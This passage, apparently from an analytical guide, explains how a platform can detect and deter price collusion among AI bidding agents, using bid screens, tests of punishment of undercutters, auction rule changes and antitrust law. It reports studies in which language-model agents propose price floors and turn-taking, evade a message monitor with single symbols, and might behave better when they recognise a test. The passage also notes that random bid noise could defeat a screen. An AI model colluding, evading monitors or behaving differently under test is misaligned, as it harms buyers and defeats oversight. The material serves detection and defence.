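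The platform can use its comparison group to set the threshold. If it has 400 auctions that it believes to be honest and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, it sets the threshold so that 20 of them would be flagged. It should do this before looking at the suspect auctions, then check the false-alarm rate on new auctions it believes to be honest.

The right false-alarm rate depends on what an investigation costs. *Value of screening tools in cartel cases* (2023) points out that a false alarm uses resources that could go towards catching real cartels, whereas an authority may still catch a missed cartel later. Suppose an investigation costs $40, and breaking up a ring would save the buyer $1 on each of its next 200 jobs. Investigating then saves money on average if the chance of finding a ring is above 20%. The 25% screen meets that threshold, but neither version of Huber and Imhof's screen does.

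If 2% of groups rig all their auctions and the screen's errors are independent, a second flag, in another auction, raises the chance of collusion from 25% to 84%. But errors often have a lasting cause. Three honest agents that pay the same token price may fail a low-spread screen every time, so ten flags would be little more evidence of collusion than one.

### From a flag to an investigation

Huber and Imhof recommend checking whether the same group of firms or the same region keeps appearing in flagged tenders, and whether the firms take turns winning. An agent platform should first rule out data errors and shared costs. It can then compare the bidders' margins with those in similar auctions, check ownership and payment records, and look for subcontracts between the winner and the losers. If the pattern remains unexplained, the platform can ask the operators how they set their prices and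 examine their agents' messages.

The platform should keep the flag private while it investigates, because a warned cartel can change its bids or delete evidence. It should also keep paying for completed work, because close or related prices can, according to the OECD, result from coincidence or from tacit collusion, which is legal in most jurisdictions. A more direct test, covered in the next section, is to make one agent undercut the others and watch how they respond.

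Proof of collusion usually comes from evidence other than bid records. *Rigged bids, real costs* (Cardell, 2026) describes a British case in which ten construction firms were fined £60 million for rigging bids for demolition work. The evidence included emails, text messages and a notebook listing how much the firms owed one another for losing on purpose. Agents' message logs and payment records could provide similar evidence if the platform keeps them.

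### How authorities use screens

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) released a free screening tool for public buyers in 2017. It ran 12 tests on the pattern of bids, their prices and the origin of the documents, then combined the results into a suspicion score. Each buyer ran the tool on its own records, so the CMA could not pool buyers' data to improve the tool.

Sanchez-Graells (2019), in *‘Screening for Cartels’ in Public Procurement*, called the CMA's tool "fool's gold" and argued that the CMA had rushed out a faulty tool without properly analysing large datasets. Critics also objected that the CMA had chosen the tests and their weights from theory instead of learning them from data, and that the tool ignored market structure. The CMA held that a high score was only a reason to reread the bids and ask questions, and that local use made the tool flexible. It withdrew the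 tool in January 2020.

It is fair to reply that a score is not proof, but if most flags are wrong, buyers still waste time even when they treat each one only as a lead. The CMA's later approach addresses the lack of data more directly. In January 2025 it announced a trial of an AI tool that scans bids in bulk. *CMA unveils AI-powered tool to combat bid rigging in public procurement* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the CMA's chief executive considered the pilot with one government department a success. By September 2026 the CMA wanted to screen data from across the public sector, according to *Tackling bid rigging should be a national priority, UK's CMA says* (Menon, 2026).

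A screening tool may need to change a lot after its launch. South Korea's system, launched in 2006, gave so many auctions high scores that officials struggled to choose which to investigate. The authority had improved it by 2018, and 13 of the 16 cases it investigated and sanctioned with the system's help between 2007 and 2021 came in 2018 or later.

Newer systems are producing cases too. Российская газета's *ФАС впервые возбудила дело о картеле с помощью ИИ* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Russia's competition authority opened its first case based on collusion its AI system had detected by itself. The case, against two companies that maintained buildings for children's schools, is still unproven. In the Chinese city of Hefei, a model had checked more than 200,000 bid documents by June 2026 and helped police solve 324 cases, according to 吕's *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (2026). Neither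 report gives the number of false alarms, so these cases do not show how often a flag is right.

Many authorities keep their methods secret so that cartels can't learn to avoid them. Others publicise their screens to discourage collusion. Evading a screen can reduce a cartel's profits, for instance if it has to lower its prices to look competitive. But an agent operator could add random variation to its agents' losing bids, which would defeat a low-spread screen without lowering the price. The platform should therefore not rely on that screen alone.

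### What is known about AI bidders

The accuracy figures above come from human firms, mostly in construction, so they are not error rates for AI agents. Four of the five machine-learning studies also share an author, David Imhof of the Swiss Competition Commission. Of the screens, the test for related bids has the most direct evidence from language models. Xu and colleagues applied a version of it to 60 agents, but they measured how similarly separate deployments bid, not how often the test catches agents that collude. The evidence for the other screens, including spread, gaps, near-wins, rotation and stable shares, comes from human bidders.

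Agents may also collude in ways that produce different patterns. Banchio and Skrzypacz's learning programs could both ask for about $2.70 and split the jobs, with no designated winner and no cover bids. A screen that looks for a gap between the winning bid and the losing bids would find nothing. The spread would be close to zero, but so would the spread between two honest agents with equal costs who both asked for $2.05. The $2.70 bids are suspicious because the margin is high and either agent could have earned more on the next job by asking for slightly less.

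A platform can measure its screens' error rates by running auctions in which it knows whether agents were told to collude. It can assign agents the artificial costs described earlier, tell them to maximise their own profit in some runs and their joint profit in others, and apply every screen to both. The honest runs should include agents that share a model and a token price, since these are the most likely to cause false alarms. The colluding runs should include cover bids, bid rotation and agents staying out of auctions, because a screen that detects one of these may miss the others.

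## Testing whether agents punish a rival that undercuts

High bids can have causes other than collusion. An agent may have learned badly, like the trial-and-error bidders that kept returning to about $2.70. It may add a fixed markup to its cost and ignore its rivals' prices, or misread the market, for instance by treating the buyer's posted budget as the going rate. In these cases, a bidder that asked for less could win more work and keep the extra profit.

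Collusion is harder to break because rivals punish a bidder that undercuts them, leaving it worse off than if it had kept its price high. The threat of punishment can be part of an agreement, or each bidder may expect it without one.

Suppose two agents compete repeatedly for the same kind of task under the first-price rule. Each has a cost of $2 and always succeeds, and the buyer settles ties at random. If both ask $6, each makes an average of $2 per auction, or $10 over five auctions. One agent then asks $5.90 and makes $3.90 on the first job. Its profit on later jobs depends on how its rival responds.

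| Rival's response | Undercutter's profit over five auctions | Change from $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps asking $6, while the undercutter stays at $5.90 | $19.50 | +$9.50 |
| Asks $5.90 from the second auction on | $11.70 | +$1.70 |
| Asks $2 for three auctions, then both return to $6 | $5.90 | −$4.10 |

Only the price war makes this small cut unprofitable. Matching deters cuts of more than about 67 cents, which lose money over five auctions when matched. But the rival earns nothing for three auctions during a price war, so an agent that cares only about the next job has no reason to start one.

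### From simple learning programs to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning agents compete repeatedly on price. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. In an earlier summary, the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019), the researchers report that larger cuts drew larger punishments. They argue that if the agents had merely failed to learn the competitive price, the problem would presumably fade as AI improved, but better AI might not stop agents from using a punishment strategy that works.

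Q-learning takes too long to train to be practical for many firms. Language models avoid this obstacle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and saw both prices, but could not send messages. The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. Prices were lower when the agents were told that undercutting usually sells more. When the instructions only repeated the profit goal, total profits came close to a monopolist's. A 2026 revision of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2 and in first-price auctions.

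The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices up to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues reset their simulations to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence advising it to avoid price wars, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than with its own plan.

The evidence that agents actually punish a rival for undercutting is weaker. Agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and the effect faded over several periods. But an honest competitor also has a reason to lower its price when a rival does, so this pattern could be either punishment or ordinary competition.

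### When sellers can talk

Many agent markets let bidders exchange messages. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to any buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could trade one lot, at the midpoint between the matched bid and asking price.

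In most conditions, each GPT-4.1 seller could send one message per round to the other sellers. In some sessions, another model watched for collusion and could cut messages to five characters. In others, a note from the chief executive told sellers that the company tracked the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were poor.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
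|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages made sellers coordinate more and ask for higher prices, but the effect of messages on trade prices is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Sellers also seem to have lost trades by asking for too much. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests about 43 of a possible 150 trades with messages and 79 without.

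Oversight lowered prices, though some sellers got around the message limit by sending single symbols such as a downward arrow. Pressure from the chief executive had the clearest effect on prices, and oversight barely reduced that effect. But the executive's note gave each seller its own reason to refuse low-priced trades, so the $96 price is not good evidence of collusion. An operator that tells its agent to protect its margins could raise prices in the same way.

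Other sellers agreed on prices openly. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. The instructions told agents to maximise profit and did not suggest coordinating. Sellers still proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the three sellers asking prices of 65, 66 and 67. The model o3 rated each game for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These shares are rough because o3 was the only judge and was also one of the models tested.

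Such proposals were much rarer in a simulation where agents ran a whole business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that managed competing vending machines for a simulated year. About 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion, and about a fifth of those, roughly 70 emails, involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a competitor that they both charge $3.00 for water.

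When sellers agree on prices in messages, the collusion is explicit, which matters legally. The messages do not show whether the agreement would last if one seller broke it.

### Forcing one agent to undercut

Researchers disagree about whether they can measure more than prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that outcomes are the only feasible diagnostic for now, because language models are opaque. In its experiments, the price increase was 36% with three agents and 3% with five. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) offer a way to test for punishment without looking inside the model.

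They pause a running market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes. In one copy, they replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period. They then let both copies continue and compare what the rival does:

Response = (rival's price in the undisturbed copy − its price in the altered copy) / size of the forced cut

Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the researchers force one to cut its price to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the altered copy and 1.81 in the same period of the unaltered copy, its response is 1, meaning it matched the full cut.

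The copies use the same random seeds, so they should differ only because of the cut. In a check without a cut, the rival's answers matched between copies in 94–98% of calls when the researchers ran the model themselves, but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's service. The extra noise makes small responses to a cut harder to detect.

In this pricing game, even a firm that maximises only its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit that a rival cuts, so a response above zero is not enough to show punishment. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than this and check whether the rival's cut loses money.

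Three further checks help to interpret the result:

- **Placebos** are agents that cannot collude, such as one with no rival or one that counts only current profit. If they also produce high prices, the cause may be something other than collusion.
- **Changes of scale** multiply all amounts of money by ten. A real pricing strategy should scale with them, but a fixed markup does not.
- **Known punishers** confirm that the test can detect punishment. Qwen3-8B agents with instructions to punish price cuts responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cuts lost money.

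### The same high prices with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B against different rivals and then tested each trained agent against a copy of itself. On their price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The table shows one run for each kind of training.

| Qwen3-0.6B agent | Price index | Response to a 10% cut | Does undercutting pay? |
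|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.12 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against its own copy | 0.06 | 0.00 | No clear gain |
| Trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against a rival that cheats | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

A high price can be misleading. The untrained agent charged far more than a monopolist would but earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

Agents trained against copies of themselves learned to add 0.50 to their cost, whatever their rival did. That was close to the competitive markup of 0.47. When the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, the competitive markup rose to 4.73, but the agents still added 0.50.

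The last two agents in the table charged twice their cost and made about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The agent trained against a copying rival had learned that undercutting brings lower prices, so it never undercut, but it had not learned to respond when another agent did. A new competitor could therefore undercut a pair of these agents and keep the gain.

The cheating rival undercut in about half of the periods unless a price war deterred it. The agent never learned to start a price war because it almost never tried one. Instead, it learned to copy its rival's last price. When two copies of this agent met, each matched the other's cuts, which enforced the high price. The same could happen when several operators rent one bidding agent, even if nobody trained it to collude.

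This result varied between training runs. Copies of the agent kept prices high in seven of nine runs, but a 10% cut lost money in only four, and in two of those only narrowly. With so few runs, the true share of runs in which a 10% cut loses money could be from 14% to 79%. The enforcement was also weak, since cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, as in the $5.90 example. Cuts of 20% lost money.

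Among nine language-model pricing agents that received instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival that undercut it. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas an agent maximising current profit would have matched 0.37 of the cut. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Some sessions may have been too short, since prices were still falling in two of them after 100 periods.

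The agents' written responses poorly predicted their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open-weight agents did so in up to 16%, but the open-weight agents never retaliated. Tran and Yu also found that an agent that considers only current profit, and so has no reason to punish, produced the same statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had linked to punishment.

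### A test in an electricity auction

The test closest to a procurement auction comes from electricity markets. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators that learned to bid for the right to supply power. The researchers chose three suspicious cases with high prices and made one generator bid for its own short-term profit.

In two cases, rivals lowered their bids, the undercutting generator lost profit, and bids then returned towards their old levels. In the third case, rivals barely responded and the generator kept its gain. The researchers attribute the high price in that case to limits on the power lines, which shielded some generators from competition. In a task market, an agent with a rare skill could have similar market power without colluding.

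The researchers then retrained the generators with little memory and almost no concern for future profit. The punishment disappeared, but the generators' bids stayed high. So even where rivals punish undercutting, stopping the punishment may not bring prices down to the competitive level.

### Running the test on a buyer's own bidders

Most of the evidence from this test comes from pricing and trading games. What counts as punishment is different in a task auction, because the lowest bid takes the whole job, whereas a small cut in the pricing game attracts some of the rival's customers.

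Suppose two agents with costs of $2 both ask $6, and the buyer forces one down to $5.40. If the rival expects another bid of $5.40 and cares only about the next job, it will ask $5.39. Its response, the rival's cut divided by the forced cut, is $0.61 / $0.60, or about 1.02, so matching the full cut is not evidence of punishment here. If the rival instead asks $2.20, its response is about 6.3. That bid gives up far more profit than the rival needed to give up to win, which is much stronger evidence of punishment, especially if the rival later returns to $6.

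To run the test, a buyer needs a sandbox, a private copy of its market with the same rules and information about past bids. Operators supply their agents and the agents' memories, and the buyer assigns the agents artificial costs. Once bids settle, the buyer makes three copies of the sandbox in its current state. In one, it forces an agent to cut its bid. The other two continue unchanged, and the differences between them show how much bids vary by chance. The buyer follows all three copies for several auctions and compares the rivals' bids and the undercutter's profit.

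The buyer should try price cuts of several sizes, including some that last for several auctions, because a rival may ignore a small or brief cut. The buyer should also repeat the test in separately trained or freshly started markets. This need not be expensive for a platform. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models for their whole study, although they also used about 1,000 hours on their own graphics processors.

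The buyer also needs bidders it knows are competitive. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried saving and resuming simulated markets run by GPT-6-Luna, but even fresh agents did not start out competitive, so high prices that persisted could have been inertia. A buyer can include simple programs that always make the most profitable short-term bid, and see whether the language-model agents respond to undercutting more harshly than the programs do.

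Results from older or smaller models can't replace tests of the actual bidders. Most of the agents that Tran and Yu trained had 0.6 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's latest model. Even when the actual bidders are tested, an agent might behave better in a sandbox than in real bidding if it recognises the test.

If operators refuse to hand over their agents, the buyer can experiment in the live market. It can enter its own bidder, have it undercut rivals in randomly chosen auctions, and compare how they behave afterwards with how they behave after similar auctions in which it didn't undercut. The estimates will be less precise because no two live auctions are identical. The buyer's bidder also has to complete any job it wins.

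## Changing the auction to make collusion harder

A buyer that suspects collusion can change the auction's rules, starting with the pricing rule. Suppose again that every agent is certain to complete the ten-dollar task, at a cost of $1 for B, $2 for A and $3 for C. A and B run on the same provider's models, and their operators secretly agree that A will not compete.

### Why a truthful rule can be the easiest to rig

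Under the second-price rule, the price rises from $2 to C's $3, just as it did when one operator owned both agents. The agreement holds without threats because B still bids $1. A could take the job only by bidding less than that, and it would then receive $1 for work that costs it $2.

Under the first-price rule, B has to raise its own bid to profit from the agreement. If the agents know each other's costs, B would get just under $2 without the agreement. If B now asks for $2.99, A can ask for $2.98 and make 98 cents. B could promise to pay A to stay out, but B's gain from one job cannot fund the payment. At any price between $2 and $3, B gains that price minus $2 from the agreement, and A could gain almost as much by undercutting. B therefore needs a way to punish A on later jobs.

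Robinson (1985) showed in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* that rings are stable in open auctions, where bidders can see and answer each other's bids, but not in sealed first-price auctions. The clock auction that helped language models bid truthfully is therefore also easy to rig. Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988) found in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* that sealed second-price auctions also greatly help rings, even when the ring picks the wrong winner. If A and B agree that A should win, A can bid 50 cents and still be paid C's bid of $3. B would be paid only 50 cents if it undercut A.

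The advantage of the first-price rule depends on whether a ring controls its members' bids. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) shows that a ring that can only recommend bids can remove all competition among its members under the second-price rule but not under the first-price rule, while a ring that controls bids can do so under both. An operator with several agents controls their bids, as does a bidding service that sets its clients' prices. The first-price rule therefore mainly protects a buyer against agreements between separate owners.

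Marshall and Marx also show that a first-price ring without control over its members' bids must sometimes have two members bid close together. The chosen winner must bid low enough that its partner won't undercut it, and the partner must bid just above that to stop the winner from asking for more. Screening only for a gap above the winning bid would miss this pattern.

These results assume bidders that work out their best strategy. The trial-and-error bidders described earlier did the opposite, keeping prices high under the first-price rule and competing under the second-price rule. The first-price rule is better if the buyer mainly fears secret agreements between separate operators, but it can be worse if the bidders are simple learning programs.

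### Setting a lower maximum price

With a maximum price of $2.50, the ring of A and B can be paid no more than $2.50 under either rule. As with any maximum price, some jobs may go undone.

Graham and Marshall (1987) found that the auctioneer's best reserve price depends on the size of the ring. The table applies this to the ten-dollar task with three bidders, costs spread evenly between $0 and $4, and the second-price rule.

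| Bidders in the ring | Best maximum price | Tasks left undone | Buyer's average gain | Gain with a $4 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | 0% | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Two of three | $3.13 | 1% | $7.70 | $7.67 |
| All three | $2.38 | 7% | $7.11 | $6.00 |

A lower maximum recovers more than half of the loss to a ring of all three bidders, but it barely helps against a ring of two, because the bidder outside the ring already limits the price. When there is no ring, setting the maximum at $2.38 reduces the buyer's average gain from $8.00 to $7.71. The lower maximum is therefore worth setting if the chance of a ring of three is above about one in five. Entering the platform's own model as a bidder, as described earlier, avoids leaving jobs undone.

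### Changing who can bid

Limiting each owner to one bid may not lower the price. If one operator owns A and B and may enter only B, C still sets the price at $3. But the limit lets the buyer see that only two bidders are competing, not three, and it prevents an owner from using extra bids to manipulate an average-bid rule.

Strict identity checks can also protect bidding rings. Marshall and Marx find that rings earn less in first-price auctions when a member can secretly undercut its own ring under a false name. A platform that stops false names removes this risk. The checks still seem worthwhile, since false names also let agents escape bad records.

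A new independent bidder brings the price down directly. If agent D, with a cost of $2.20, joins the auction and stays out of the ring, the payment to B under the second-price rule falls from $3 to $2.20. But the buyer has to find and test D, and D may leave if it never wins.

Adding sellers also weakened tacit collusion in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, but by less than the paper reports. It gives price increases of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, all measured against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against these prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%, so even five sellers charged noticeably more than the competitive price.

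### Hiding results from a ring

A ring in a first-price auction has to find out who broke the agreement. Marshall and Marx assume that the auctioneer announces nothing, so a ring member that was supposed to win but lost can't tell whether its partner or an outsider undercut it. If the platform names the winners, a ring that gains enough from cooperating can again remove all competition among its members. Hiding results does little to prevent collusion under the second-price rule, where the ring doesn't need this information.

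Some evidence suggests that hiding prices also weakens tacit collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* hid one seller's past prices from its only rival. The price increase fell from 22% to 7% with a DeepSeek model and from 57% to 42% with GPT-5-mini. The seller whose prices were hidden could still see both sellers' prices, so the experiment doesn't test a market where neither can see the other's.

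Honest agents that learn from past auctions need some of the same information that a bidding ring uses. Announcing the winning bid made the trial-and-error bidders compete much harder under the first-price rule. A platform could instead publish the weekly range of winning bids for each type of task, without names. An honest agent could then estimate its chance of winning at each price, while a ring would struggle to work out who undercut it on a particular job. This works poorly for rare tasks, because a week's results might cover only one or two jobs.

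### Making punishment and signalling harder

Bundling jobs makes undercutting more profitable and leaves fewer later jobs in which other agents can punish it. Suppose two agents with costs of $2 take turns winning 100 jobs at $6, so each expects to make $200. Undercutting on the first job earns an agent about $2 more than its average share, but a price war could cost it nearly $200. If the buyer puts all 100 jobs into one contract, undercutting earns almost $400 at once. Undercutting then pays unless the agent expects at least one more contract of that size. Irregular timing also helps, because an agent that doesn't know when the next contract will come has less to lose from a price war.

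Bundling can cost more than the ring does. In the earlier comparison, choosing an agent for each task produced $1.28 more surplus per task than always using A, or $128 more over 100 tasks. The ring of A and B takes $100 over the same 100 tasks by raising the price from $2 to $3. Bundling is therefore best for very similar tasks that the same agent would win anyway, and irregular timing is best for work that can wait.

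Blocking messages between bidders requires little change if bids already consist of fixed fields, but it also stops honest agents from arranging subcontracts. *Collusion through communication in auctions* reports that non-binding messages before one-off sealed auctions had dramatic effects in laboratory experiments. In the metals market that Agrawal and colleagues simulated, sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds unless they could message each other.

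A platform can't block communication channels it doesn't run, and agents can also signal each other through their bids. Agrawal and colleagues describe one-cent cuts in asking prices as a possible signal that a seller wants to cooperate. Requiring bids in steps of ten cents would prevent such small cuts, but it would also make ties more common.

The buyer can also assign some tasks centrally so that bidders who limit the ring's price stay in the market. C never wins, with or without the ring, so it may leave. A and B could then charge up to the buyer's maximum. Giving C one task in ten at $3.10 gives it a reason to stay. The buyer pays 10 cents more than the ring's price on those tasks, which averages one cent across all tasks.

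### Auctions that leave a ring nothing to gain

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) shows how to design payments that make collusion pointless. Suppose only A and B bid, and each has a cost anywhere from $0 to $4. Without collusion, the buyer pays $2.67 on average under the second-price rule. If the agents collude, they can hold a private auction to decide which of them will bid unopposed, and the buyer pays $4.

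In Che and Kim's alternative, the lower bidder does the work, but the buyer pays a fixed $2.67 to the losing bidder, which then pays the winner its bid. In equilibrium, an agent with cost *c* bids $2 + *c*/3. B therefore bids $2.33 and A bids $2.67. A receives $2.67 from the buyer, passes $2.33 to B and keeps 33 cents. B makes $1.33 after its $1 cost.

The agents together receive $2.67 whatever they bid, so their joint profit is highest when the cheaper one does the work, which already happens without collusion. The buyer could get the same result by paying a consortium of the agents a fixed $2.67 and letting it choose who does the job.

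The guarantee has conditions that agent markets may not meet:

- **The agents must agree to take part before they can collude.** Otherwise they can refuse the job whenever both costs are above $2.67, which happens one time in nine.
- **They must care only about average profit and have money to spare.** If their costs are $3 and $4, the winner bids $3 and the loser has to pay 33 cents out of its own pocket.
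- **Everyone must know the range of possible costs.** The buyer needs it to set the fixed payment, and the agents need it to choose their bids.
- **Ring members must not know each other's costs.** This matters when the buyer's best rule would sometimes pass over the cheapest agent. A bidding service that sees all its clients' costs would violate this condition.

*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009) drops the first condition and lets bidders collude on whether to take part. The buyer can still do as well as it would without collusion if at least one bidder is outside the ring, if there are several rings, or if the best auction without collusion would sometimes leave the job unassigned. The paper's best auction sometimes gives no ring member the job, which is another reason to have a way to do some of the work outside the auction.

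For ten-dollar jobs, a fixed price for a batch of similar tasks is probably the most practical option. The buyer can base the price on past bills, but it will overpay if colluding bidders inflated those bills.

### Mixing models and learning methods

If copies of one model can easily keep prices high together, a platform might hope to prevent this by admitting different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four small models in simulated markets with four sellers and no messages between them. Each combination of models ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The profit index is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit.

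| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The profit index averaged 0.31 across all seven mixed combinations, including three with GPT-5 nano that are not in the table. It averaged 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

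Buyers care more about prices than about sellers' profits, and prices fell further. They averaged 2.08 in the single-model markets and 1.72 in the mixed ones, a drop of 17%. Most of that drop comes from GPT-5 nano, because prices in its single-model markets drifted so high that customers left. Without the markets that included it, the drop is only 4%.

The market with one of each model had the lowest price, but only five of its 20 runs had settled. Its profit index was also lower than in single-model markets, but the evidence for this weakens after correcting for seven comparisons (*p* rises from 0.017 to 0.117). Mixing Gemini with Claude seems to have made collusion worse. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and prices then fell and stopped close to the monopoly level.

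In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairing agents with different learning methods lowered prices more than pairing models of different sizes. Two equally patient DeepSeek agents charged 22% above the competitive price. Pairing one with a Q-learning program cut that to 2% if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left it at 21%. When one agent was instructed to consider only current profit, prices fell to 10% above the competitive level, but the same change with GPT-5-mini left them 36% above it.

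The market closest to an auction gives weaker evidence that mixing models lowers prices. In Agrawal and colleagues' simulation, the average trade price was $91.44 when all the sellers were GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and $89.37 when the two were mixed, and the confidence intervals overlap. A platform has good reasons to admit several models, such as surviving an outage, but it should test the combinations it has because it can't assume that variety will lower prices.

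Instructions not to collude are an even less certain remedy. A simple instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. However, Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. A buyer also can't easily check what instructions an independent operator gives its agent.

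### What to do after a finding

The platform's response should depend on the strength of its evidence. If it has only a suspicious pattern of bids, it is justified only in asking the operators for an explanation. Profit alone is a poor guide to who is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, for example, Gemini kept prices high but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced slightly below it.

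If the platform finds a hidden common owner or messages about prices, it can exclude the operators, but this may hurt the buyer. Without A and B, C is the only bidder. Unless the buyer has set a maximum price, C can ask for almost $10, while the ring charged only $3. Exclusion therefore works best when other agents can replace the ring, or when the platform can recruit replacements first.

The platform can punish an operator for colluding by keeping its deposit, which doesn't remove a competitor from the auction. If a ring gains $1 on each of 200 jobs and the platform catches one ring in four, the ring will lose money on average only if the deposit is above $800. The registration terms should list exactly what forfeits the deposit, such as exchanging prices with a rival or hiding a common owner. High prices alone should not forfeit it, because honest agents can charge them too.

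The platform could also promise to return the deposit of the first operator that reports a ring and to pay that operator a reward. This would give A a reason to break the agreement even under the second-price rule, where A would lose money by undercutting B.

A platform that finds evidence that separate operators agreed to collude should save the bids, messages and payment records, then report the evidence to a competition authority. It should ask the authority before confronting the operators.

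### When coordinated prices are illegal

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements, decisions by business associations and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Neither law usually applies when an operator's agent sees a rival's prices and independently decides not to undercut them. Courts hesitate to forbid such decisions because any sensible firm takes its rivals' prices into account. To infer an agreement from similar prices, they need further evidence, such as secret contacts or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

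A shared pricing service can link competitors that have not communicated directly. In the Eturas case of 2016, a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting publicly or reporting it.

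The main US example is RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. Renters began suing the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022, alleging that the software helped landlords collude. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court has approved the settlements. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the fund at $359,925,000. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their practices. The court did not decide who was right, so the settlements don't establish when shared pricing software is illegal.

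Government cases have produced settlements too. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The settlement that the US Department of Justice proposed with RealPage in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data to set current rents, and from training on such data unless it is at least 12 months old.

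New state laws go further in some respects. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. The law also makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive a motion to dismiss. New York's law, signed in October 2025, covers only residential rents and targets software that coordinates them between landlords.

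For agent auctions, the main legal risk is therefore a service that uses one client's private costs or bids to set a competitor's price. Bidders do not share that information just by renting the same language model. A platform can reduce the risk by requiring bidding services to keep each client's data separate and to use only public information about rivals.
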